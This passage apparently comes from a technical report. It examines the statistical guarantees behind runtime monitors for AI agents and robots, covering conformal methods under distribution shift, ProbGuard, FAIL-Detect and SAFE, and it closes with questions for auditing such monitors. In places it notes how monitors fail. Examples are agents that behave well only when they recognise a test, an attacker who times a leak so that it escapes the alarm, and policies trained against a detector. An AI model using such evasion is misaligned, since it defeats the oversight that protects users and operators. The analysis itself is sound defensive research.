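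*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) recommends such martingales for detecting when a system's inputs begin to change. Like a two-sample test, a martingale can detect only changes that affect the quantity being tested. If that quantity is the forecast error, the tester has to know how each run ended. Neither method provides any information about the first run after an update, and the violation rate may have doubled even if a test on 50 runs detects no change.

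### Weighting the calibration runs

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the tester can correct the margin with *weighted conformal prediction*, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. This method weights each calibration run by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of its input in deployment divided by the probability of that input in calibration.

In the example with strangers, a run in which a stranger writes has weight 0.20/0.05 = 4, and any other run has weight 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Of 200 calibration runs, 10 involve a stranger. The weights of those 10 runs add up to 40, and the weights of the other 190 add up to 160. The software sorts the scores and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score, until the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total, which includes the weight of the new run. The score at that point is the margin. Using this margin restores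 the 95 per cent coverage.

The correction reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 200 weighted runs are worth about 136 unweighted ones. The new run also carries weight, and the method treats its score as infinite because it is still unknown. For a new run with a stranger, this weight is 4 out of 204, or 2 per cent of the total. That is more than α = 0.01, so the margin for that run is infinite at this level, although 200 unweighted runs would be about twice the minimum needed for a finite margin.

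The tester in this example can count both kinds of input. For whole emails or documents, nobody knows the likelihood ratio. Prinster and colleagues point out that it is difficult to estimate for such complex inputs, and that estimation error removes the guarantee. If a kind of task appears in deployment but never occurred in calibration, the ratio is infinite and there are no runs to reweight.

Weighting also assumes that the agent has not changed. If version 4.3 treats strangers differently from version 4.2, the margin will be wrong even if the weights for the mail are correct.

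### Allowing for a bounded shift

To use *robust conformal prediction*, the tester needs an upper limit on how much the distribution has changed, but does not need to know how it has changed. A common measure of the change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the distance between calibration and deployment is at most 0.10, the coverage of a 95 per cent margin may fall to 85 per cent in deployment, but no lower.

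The tester can keep the coverage at 1 − α despite a distance of up to s by calibrating at α − s. For α = 0.05 and s = 0.03, the calibration level is 0.02, which requires at least 49 runs instead of 19. If s is at least as large as α, the margin is infinite regardless of the number of runs.

This makes the method useless for large changes. The AUROC of 0.83 in the study by Needham and colleagues, for example, is possible only if the distance between the test and deployment material is at least 0.42. The method also gives only a worst-case figure. In the example with strangers, the distance is 0.15, so coverage could fall from 95 to 80 per cent, but it actually falls to 92.6 per cent.

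Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to the monitors of Lindemann, Qin and colleagues. They write ε for the bound s and δ for α, and also allow other measures of distance. They added independent random noise to each step of a simulated F-16's altitude curve, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. At step 100, a neural network forecast the next five steps, and the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay at or above 60 feet until step 105.

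With α = 0.2 and s = 0.142, the robust margin is the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 scores, while the ordinary method would use the 1,601st. The researchers repeated the test 50 times with 100 deployed runs each. When they calibrated the robustness value directly, only the robust margin reached the required 80 per cent coverage. Their indirect methods, which bound the error at every future step, reached 80 per cent even without the correction because their margins were already wider than necessary.

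In the theorem, s is a bound on the distance between the two distributions of whole trajectories. With independent noise at 106 steps, that distance is about 0.74, which would make the margin infinite. The method still works because the proof requires only the distance between the two distributions of *scores*, which is never larger and often much smaller. The researchers estimated this distance from 1,000 trajectories of each kind.

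But a tester with 1,000 deployed trajectories could calibrate on them directly, with no shift to allow for. At α = 0.2, four trajectories would be enough for a finite margin. Zhao and colleagues explain that they estimated the distance only to validate the method, and that in practice s is a tuning parameter, as in robust control. The coverage guarantee then depends on the engineer's choice of s.

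Their second test shows where a usable bound could come from. A simulated robot arm picked up a box, presented it to a human inspector and put it down elsewhere, with a speed limit near the inspector. In deployment, the box started one centimetre further in each of two directions. The monitor forecast 516 steps and used 1,500 calibration runs. The estimated distance between the direct method's scores in test and in deployment was 0.051, so the margin moves from the 1,201st to the 1,278th score.

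In this case, the starting positions alone bound the distance between the trajectory distributions. In both calibration and deployment, the starting positions are uniform over a square with sides of 20 centimetres. The two squares overlap by 90.25 per cent, so the distance between the starting distributions is 0.0975. If nothing else changed, and ignoring the researchers' decision to leave out failed grasps, the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories cannot be larger. A tester could have used this figure without any deployed runs. Weighting would not have worked, because almost a tenth of the deployed starting positions never occur in calibration.

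The paper's indirect methods use a single score for all forecast steps instead of dividing α among them. The researchers shortened the robot arm's forecast to 13 steps for these methods. Dividing α would have given a finite margin only for distances below 0.2/13, or about 0.015, but the estimated distance was 0.076.

### A small change with a large effect

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of agents. Its rules can refer to space as well as time, for example "drone 1 can always reach a drone below 50 metres within a given communication time". The researchers simulated swarms of five, seven and ten drones flying between obstacles, with 500 calibration runs. For deployment, they changed only the drones' reference speed, from 6 to 5.9.

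A reduction of less than 2 per cent changed the forecast errors considerably. For a rule about a single drone, the estimated distance was 0.172, which at α = 0.2 moves the margin from the 401st to the 487th of 500 scores. For the rule about communication, the distances were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for the three swarm sizes. With five drones, the ordinary direct margin fell short of 80 per cent coverage.

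The researchers also compared three neural networks as predictors, with a target coverage of 70 per cent and s = 0.217, the largest of the three estimated distances. Coverage over 100 deployed runs was 78 per cent for a recurrent network, 69 per cent for a convolutional network and 87 per cent for a transformer. The 69 per cent result is not evidence against the guarantee, because each network was tested in only one experiment. But the same margin would cover about 92 per cent of runs like those in the calibration set, so the small change in speed seems to have lowered the convolutional network's coverage by about as much as the guarantee allows.

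An office agent has no setting comparable to the drone's reference speed, and nobody can say how much a new sentence in its prompt shifts the distribution of its runs. Given the drone result, it is hard to argue that a change is harmless because it looks small.

### Adjusting the margin from outcomes

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It widens the margin after each error and narrows it slightly after each success. The working level αₜ changes after run t by the rule

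αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the margin failed and 0 if it held, and γ is a step size. For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. After five errors in a row, αₜ is 0.0025, too low for a finite margin from 200 calibration runs. The monitor then reports only "inconclusive" for the next five runs.

If the method starts at α₁ = 0.05, the share of errors over T runs differs from α by at most (0.95 + γ)/(γT). This holds for every possible sequence of runs, but the bound is loose until there have been many runs. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 runs, so the error rate could be as high as 14.6 per cent. After 10,000 runs, the bound is about one point.

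Even then, the method limits only the average; Prinster and colleagues describe guarantees of this kind as bounds on long-term average risk. The method could make all its errors on strangers' requests and none on ordinary mail, or fail often in the week after each update and rarely enough later to keep the average within the bound.

It also needs the outcome of every run soon after the run ends. For the 30-minute rule, the outcome is known as soon as the agent finishes. But a leaked file may not be discovered until months later, and when the monitor stops a run, no one finds out how it would have ended.

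### Calibrating on dependent steps

If an agent never restarts, the tester has to calibrate on steps of one long trace. Conformal methods for such data require the process to be stationary and *mixing*, meaning that the past gradually loses its influence on later steps. The tester can then use steps that are far enough apart to be nearly independent.

Spacing scores far enough apart to be nearly independent can require a very long trace. Suppose that only the phase carries over from one step to the next in the agent that switches between a careful and a careless phase with probability 0.001 per step. The tester needs 19 scores to calibrate at α = 0.05. The scored steps must be about 3,400 apart to keep the loss of coverage from the remaining dependence to at most one percentage point, so the trace must contain about 65,000 steps. Nineteen consecutive steps would almost certainly come from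 a single phase, and the margin would be wrong as soon as the agent switched.

The spacing depends on how fast the process mixes. A tester can estimate that speed from the trace only if the trace includes enough switches. An agent that keeps permanent notes may not mix at all, because a note from its first week can affect its behaviour for as long as it runs.

### When the company changes the policy itself

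The likelihood ratio is known exactly when a company replaces one policy with another and can calculate the probability that each assigns to any action. The company then knows how the distribution of actions will change, though not how the environment will respond. Prinster and colleagues use this ratio to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe old one.

The method caps the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one at β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A very low cap gives the old policy, and a very high cap gives the new one. Suppose a stranger asks the office agent for a confidential file. Version 4.2 refers the request to a colleague in 90 per cent of cases, answers from public material in 8 per cent and sends the file, which breaks the rule, in 2 per cent. For version 4.3, the figures are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The company will accept a risk of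 5 per cent and has recorded 200 such decisions by version 4.2, with 4 violations.

| Policy | Refers | Answers | Sends file | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Cap β = 1.5 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 4.95% |
| Cap β = 2 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 6.2% |
| Version 4.3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 12.2% |

The estimated risk is a weighted share of violations in the old data, with the next decision also counted as a violation at the largest possible weight. This makes the estimate higher than the figure for sending the file. The software raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimate exceeds 5 per cent, here at about 1.5.

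Under this cap, the agent draws an action from version 4.3 and either carries it out or rejects it and draws again. It carries out every referral, 40 per cent of the answers and 30 per cent of the attempts to send the file.

Choosing the boldest candidate policy that looks safe favours lucky estimates, just as choosing the predictor with the smallest margin does. The theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* takes the choice of cap into account. The expected loss is at most

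α + max(α, B − α) · r

where B is the largest possible loss and r is the average relative change in the cap when a different example drops out of the data. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and r = 0.01, the limit is just under 6 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the old policy's risk is at most α, that both policies can take the same actions, and that the inputs keep the same distribution. It also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds of changes. The software approximates them, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments.

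In one experiment, the method selected training data for a model. The model started with 48 records, and the method added ten more, one at a time, favouring those for which the model's predictions were most uncertain. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to be forbidden. On three datasets, the method kept the risk of choosing a forbidden record at the target of 20 per cent while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the limit on risk.

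In another experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design and was retrained after each round. The share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80 per cent without the method, but followed the chosen limit when the method was used. The best designs came from moderate limits, with α above 0.6, because the model wasted fewer attempts. Nobody would accept risks that high for confidential files. A third experiment, on medical answers, tested a related method on random splits of one dataset and involved no shift.

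The ratios multiply across the actions in a run. If each of 20 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the new version, the whole run is 38 times as likely, and a single recorded run would dominate the estimate. A company that uses a model through a vendor's interface may not be able to see the probabilities.

### Failures without a statistical repair

All these repairs need something that connects the recorded runs to the deployed ones, such as a likelihood ratio, a bound, a stream of outcomes or a mixing process. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test removes this connection, because its bad behaviour is absent from the test data and no weighting can reveal it. The company has to draw a random sample of deployed runs instead and check how they ended. This works only if the agent cannot tell which runs will be sampled, and it detects violations only after they have happened.

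The same applies to any behaviour that becomes possible only after deployment. If version 4.3 can use a file-sharing tool that version 4.2 lacked, runs of version 4.2 contain no information about how often version 4.3 will share the wrong file.

An attacker who can choose the inputs poses a different problem, because the attacker does not draw runs at random. Every guarantee so far, except the long-run bound of adaptive conformal inference, is a probability over randomly drawn runs. In the example verdict, the monitor raises an alarm at the second confidential file, and none of 60 recorded violations escaped it. An attacker who learns this can write a message that makes the agent reply while the *first* file is open. Every such run escapes the alarm, even though the estimate from the third-quarter log was correct.

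Weighting fails against an attacker because the likelihood ratio for his message is enormous or infinite. Guarantees that assume a bounded shift fail too, because he can move the distribution as far as he likes. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run error rate even against an attacker, but he may want only one leaked file, and he can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

If a company draws its test runs from a fixed collection of known attacks, the guarantee covers that collection but stops applying once attackers adapt to the monitor. Against such attackers, the company needs an assumption that does not come from recorded runs, like the file server's limit. If the mail server refuses every external message while a confidential file is open, the agent cannot break the rule by email, whatever the attacker writes. That protection fails if the mail server has no record of which files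 are open or if the agent can send messages another way.

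## Examining published monitors and their claimed guarantees

ProbGuard is the published monitor most like the one in the office example. It learns a Markov chain from an agent's traces, looks up the risk of the current state and intervenes when that risk is too high. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues described the first version in *Pro2Guard* (2025) and renamed the monitor when they revised the paper for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference. The work is a good test case because it reports a PAC guarantee and enough about the experiments to check whether the guarantee applies to them.

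### How ProbGuard works

In one of the paper's examples, a household robot must never switch on a microwave with a fork inside. Two predicates, "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on", give four states, and a fifth marks the end of the task. The software counts the moves between these states in recorded traces and applies smoothing. In the resulting chain, the risk of reaching the unsafe state is 4 per cent at the start and 34 per cent once the fork is in the microwave. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the monitor intervenes two steps before the violation.

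The monitor can halt the agent, ask the user, or re-prompt the language model with a description of the state and the reason for the alarm, so that the model can choose another action. The chain stays the same during a run, so the monitor can calculate the risk of every state in advance. This reduces the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to between 5 and 29 milliseconds.

The 2025 version intervenes when the risk rises above a limit, while the revised version intervenes when the probability of staying safe drops below a threshold. A risk limit of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a safety threshold of 0.9. All thresholds given below are safety thresholds.

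The researchers learn a separate chain for each task or driving scenario. This avoids mixing tasks with different risks, but it also means that they test the monitor only on tasks for which they already have traces. An office agent rarely gets exactly the same task twice, so the company using it would have to record new runs for each task, or pool different tasks and accept a less accurate chain.

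### Results on household tasks

The first test used a language-model agent in a household simulator, on tasks that could lead to unsafe behaviour. The researchers compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier system that some of them developed, which enforces hand-written rules. A run can count as both unsafe and completed.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
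| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, halts below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, halts below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| ProbGuard, halts below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, halts below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, re-prompts below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest threshold, halting almost eliminates unsafe runs, but the agent completes only about one task in ten. Completion falls by 49 percentage points, although only 41 per cent of runs were unsafe without a monitor. So of every 100 runs, the monitor halts at least 8, and possibly as many as 49, that would have finished safely.

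The chain provides useful information, since it outperforms random refusal. Refusing 94 per cent of all tasks at random would also reduce unsafe runs to 2.60 per cent, but only 3.8 per cent of tasks would be completed. Re-prompting compares even better, with a completion rate of 47.74 per cent against about 21 per cent for random refusal at the same level of safety. After a re-prompt, however, the agent is in a situation that does not appear in the traces used to learn the chain.

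AgentSpec, a stronger baseline, halves the share of unsafe runs without reducing task completion. It beats ProbGuard on both measures when ProbGuard is set to halt below 0.5 or 0.3. ProbGuard can reduce unsafe runs further than AgentSpec, but it then completes fewer tasks.

The abstract of the 2025 version gives a more favourable impression, reporting that ProbGuard enforces safety on up to 93.6 per cent of unsafe tasks and maintains up to 80.4 per cent task completion. The first figure comes from halting the agent and the second from re-prompting it, so no single setting achieves both. The 80.4 per cent is also relative to the agent without a monitor, which completes 59.38 per cent of tasks. With the monitor, it completes 47.74 per cent.

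### Results on driving

The second test used Apollo, an open-source driving system, in seven simulated scenarios in which the car breaks a traffic law or has a collision. Many traffic laws involve timing, which the chain's simple predicates do not express, so the researchers added a predicate that records whether the car has broken the law in the last 100 time frames.

The 2025 version reports detections and warning times but no false alarms, which the revised version adds. Together they give this picture:

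| Safety threshold | Scenarios with the violation predicted | Warning time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 2025 abstract highlights the perfect detection rate and the warning time of 38.66 seconds. Both figures come from the last row, where the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every drive would have the same detection and false-alarm rates and would warn at least as early.

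The risks in the chain help to explain this result. In one scenario, the car turns left across oncoming traffic. The collision risk in the chain is 47 per cent when the road ahead is clear and the car is almost stationary, 42 per cent when the road is clear and the car is moving, and 57 per cent when the car is moving and a vehicle with right of way is ahead. With a safety threshold of 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds 30 per cent, so it raises one in all three states. The warning time of 23.87 seconds therefore probably reflects little more than how long the car drove before the collision. With a threshold of 0.5, only the third state triggers an alarm, and the warning time drops to 1.76 seconds.

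The risks are this high partly because the researchers selected scenarios that lead to violations. In ordinary traffic, violations would be much rarer. If one drive in a thousand ended in a violation and the error rates stayed the same, the 0.5 threshold would produce about 750 false alarms for each correct one.

### ProbGuard's guarantee and its data

The revised paper proves a PAC guarantee for properties about reaching or avoiding a set of states. The proof applies to an algorithm that keeps sampling until every state has enough recorded steps. In the experiments, the researchers used 30 traces per task or scenario.

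By their own analysis, 30 traces are far too few. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a guarantee for one property requires between 185 and 1,016 traces. The uniform guarantee, which covers all such properties at once, requires between 530 and about 100,000 on the household agents. By the Okamoto bound, 30 traces give a margin of error of 25 percentage points. If 3 of the 30 are unsafe, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is 2 to 27 per cent, so the tester cannot tell whether the true risk is above the strictest monitor's 10 per cent intervention threshold.

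Direct sampling needs 185 runs for the same ε and δ, the lowest figure in the analysis, and uses no chain. The theorem behind this figure covers only the risk at the start of a run, but ProbGuard also looks up risks mid-run, for example when the fork is already in the microwave. For the same margin there, the tester needs 185 runs that reach that state, or about 925 runs in total if one in five reaches it.

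The monitor's queries therefore need the uniform guarantee, which the appendix proves. The appendix's stopping rule corrects for the chain's conditioning twice, once by multiplying the required number of steps and once by reducing ε. This double correction requires more data than the underlying theorem does, but it does not invalidate the guarantee. The extra data is useful because the proof has the same gap in its sampling step as the published proof of that theorem.

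Even with enough traces, a margin of 0.1 would be too wide for a risk limit of 0.1. The monitor could halt the agent in a state with an estimated risk of 11 per cent and a true risk of 1 per cent, or let it continue in a state with an estimated risk of 9 per cent and a true risk of 19 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's moves between the chosen states form a Markov chain.

The 2025 version claims more than the revised one, with a weaker argument. It promises bounded error "across all CTL properties" and describes the resulting interventions as "both justified and statistically reliable". However, its condition for sufficient data leaves out the conditioning of the chain, so meeting it makes the transition probabilities accurate to within ε, but not necessarily the risks. For the mailbox agent, transition probabilities with a margin of 0.1 would be useless for estimating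 the risk. The revised version includes the conditioning and limits the theorem to a narrower class of properties.

Wang and colleagues reply that the monitor is useful without certification. The household results support this, since ProbGuard did much better than random refusal. ProbGuard is also better tested than AgentGuard and TriCEGAR, whose papers report no detection or false-alarm rates. But a monitor without certification has to be judged by its measured error rates, and ProbGuard's were poor in the driving results. Establishing the PAC guarantee would take a much larger experiment.

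The evidence also comes only from household and driving simulations. The 2025 version leaves out assistants that handle email, calendars and banking, on the grounds that benchmarks for them contain less randomness and make violations easier to predict. That may be true of the benchmarks, but the monitor remains untested on agents like the one in the office.

### Conformal failure detectors for robots

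Several recent monitors for learned robot policies set their alarm thresholds with conformal prediction. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, FAIL-Detect, which monitors robots that have learned from human demonstrations to do tasks such as folding a towel.

FAIL-Detect is trained and calibrated only on successful runs. In its best-performing version, a neural network learns what the robot's camera images and joint positions look like in those runs. It scores each new moment, with higher scores for observations that differ more from the ones it was trained on. A separate set of successful runs determines the alarm threshold, μₜ + hₜ, where μₜ is the average score at time t and hₜ is a margin. The threshold varies with time because some phases of a task normally produce higher scores than others.

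The method chooses the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α. Like the single score for a whole run described earlier, this allows the monitor to check as often as it likes. The guarantee is

P(alarm at any time, given that the run succeeds) ≤ α

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that scored runs at random could meet it at α = 0.05 while catching only about 5 per cent of failures.

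Xu and colleagues avoid failure data for practical reasons. In one simple task, placing a square part on a peg, the robot dropped the part early or late, left it tilted in several different ways or never picked it up. They cite an earlier project that had to collect about 2,000 robot runs to train a failure classifier. Without failure data, their monitor detects unfamiliar situations, which are not always failures. In one test, the robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. It could still succeed, but a successful run with the green towel is not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the limit on false alarms does not apply to it.

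*Vision-language-action models*, robot policies that follow instructions in ordinary language, routinely face unfamiliar situations. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector for these policies on both successful and failed runs. The detector takes the policy's internal features, the numbers computed in its last layer before it chooses an action, and converts them into a failure score. The paper reports that failing runs have similar features across different tasks, which suggests that a detector could recognise failures on tasks it has never seen. The training data need only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when the robot began to fail.

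They compared several detectors in four simulated set-ups, leaving some tasks out of the training data. These are average AUROC values:

| Detector | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, two versions | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.78 |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Distance to the nearest recorded runs | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Learning from failures helped mainly on new tasks. On familiar ones, a simple comparison with recorded runs did almost as well. Results varied considerably between policies, and SAFE's AUROC on new tasks was only 0.72 to 0.73 with the OpenVLA policy. AUROC does not show how many failures a detector catches at a particular threshold, so two detectors with an AUROC of 0.78 can have very different miss rates at the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

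Like FAIL-Detect, SAFE sets its threshold using successful runs on training tasks, so it also bounds only the false-alarm rate. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, points out that this guarantee can fail on new tasks. *SAFE* reports that the kind of robot policy it monitors succeeds on 80 to 90 per cent of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent of new ones.

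A smaller problem arises even on familiar tasks. The researchers calibrated the threshold on runs from the set they had used to tune the detector and decide how to combine the internal features. Those runs may therefore have somewhat lower failure scores than new successful runs, which would make the threshold too low. The effect may be slight, but the formal guarantee requires fresh calibration runs.

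The paper also states that an alarm lets the user declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α". This figure is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are correct, which also depends on how often the robot fails and what share of those failures the detector catches.

Later detectors use other signals. Wan and colleagues describe FIPER, which needs no failed runs and combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the robot's next actions. HideAndSeek uses one label per run to learn which steps of a failed run show signs of failure. Foresight uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and calibrates its failure predictions conformally. Ward and colleagues' detector, also based on a world model, has only 570,000 parameters and needs no examples of failure. Its detection rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the next-best learned method's.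 These improvements matter in practice, but using conformal prediction to set the threshold does not turn a measured detection rate into a guarantee.

Wan and colleagues also warn that conformal failure detection holds for a fixed policy but weakens if someone trains the policy against the detector. Such training rewards runs with low failure scores, including failures that the detector scores as familiar. The detector could then miss more failures even as its false-alarm rate falls, and the guarantee would not show this because it covers only false alarms.

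### Questions to ask about a monitor

A reader can check most of these points without repeating any experiments. Seven questions cover the problems in the published monitors.

1. Which error does the guarantee limit? If the claim is that the monitor catches nearly all violations, a theorem about false alarms does not support it. FAIL-Detect and SAFE have only a theorem of that kind.

2. How many runs does the theorem require, and how many did the testers record? The guarantee does not apply if they recorded too few, however good the monitor looks in tests. ProbGuard's 30 traces are below every figure in its own analysis.

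3. At what point in a run does the guarantee hold? One that holds only at the start cannot support a verdict in the middle of a run.

4. Where did the calibration runs come from, and what else did the testers use them for? The claim fails if the runs come from different tasks or another version of the agent and nobody has corrected for the difference. It also fails if the testers used the same runs to tune the monitor.

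5. What are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold? A paper that gives only one of them has not shown that the monitor works. Nor has a paper whose monitor does no better than an alarm on every run, as with ProbGuard's driving results at 0.7.

6. Who decided which runs were failures, and how often are they wrong? An error rate as large as α is enough to undermine the calibration. Suppose a detector has 200 calibration runs labelled as successes, but 10 of them are really failures and have the 10 highest scores. For α = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st score, which belongs to one of those failures. The detector then misses every failure that scores no higher. Wan and colleagues note that studies rarely report how often human labels are wrong, and they cite work in which advanced AI models judged a failed attempt to open a drawer a success.

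7. Has anyone changed the agent since calibration, or trained it against the monitor? If so, the old guarantee no longer applies, and the testers need to calibrate again on new runs. For policies trained against a monitor, Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the monitor's error on runs from both the start and the end of training, with the same method of labelling.
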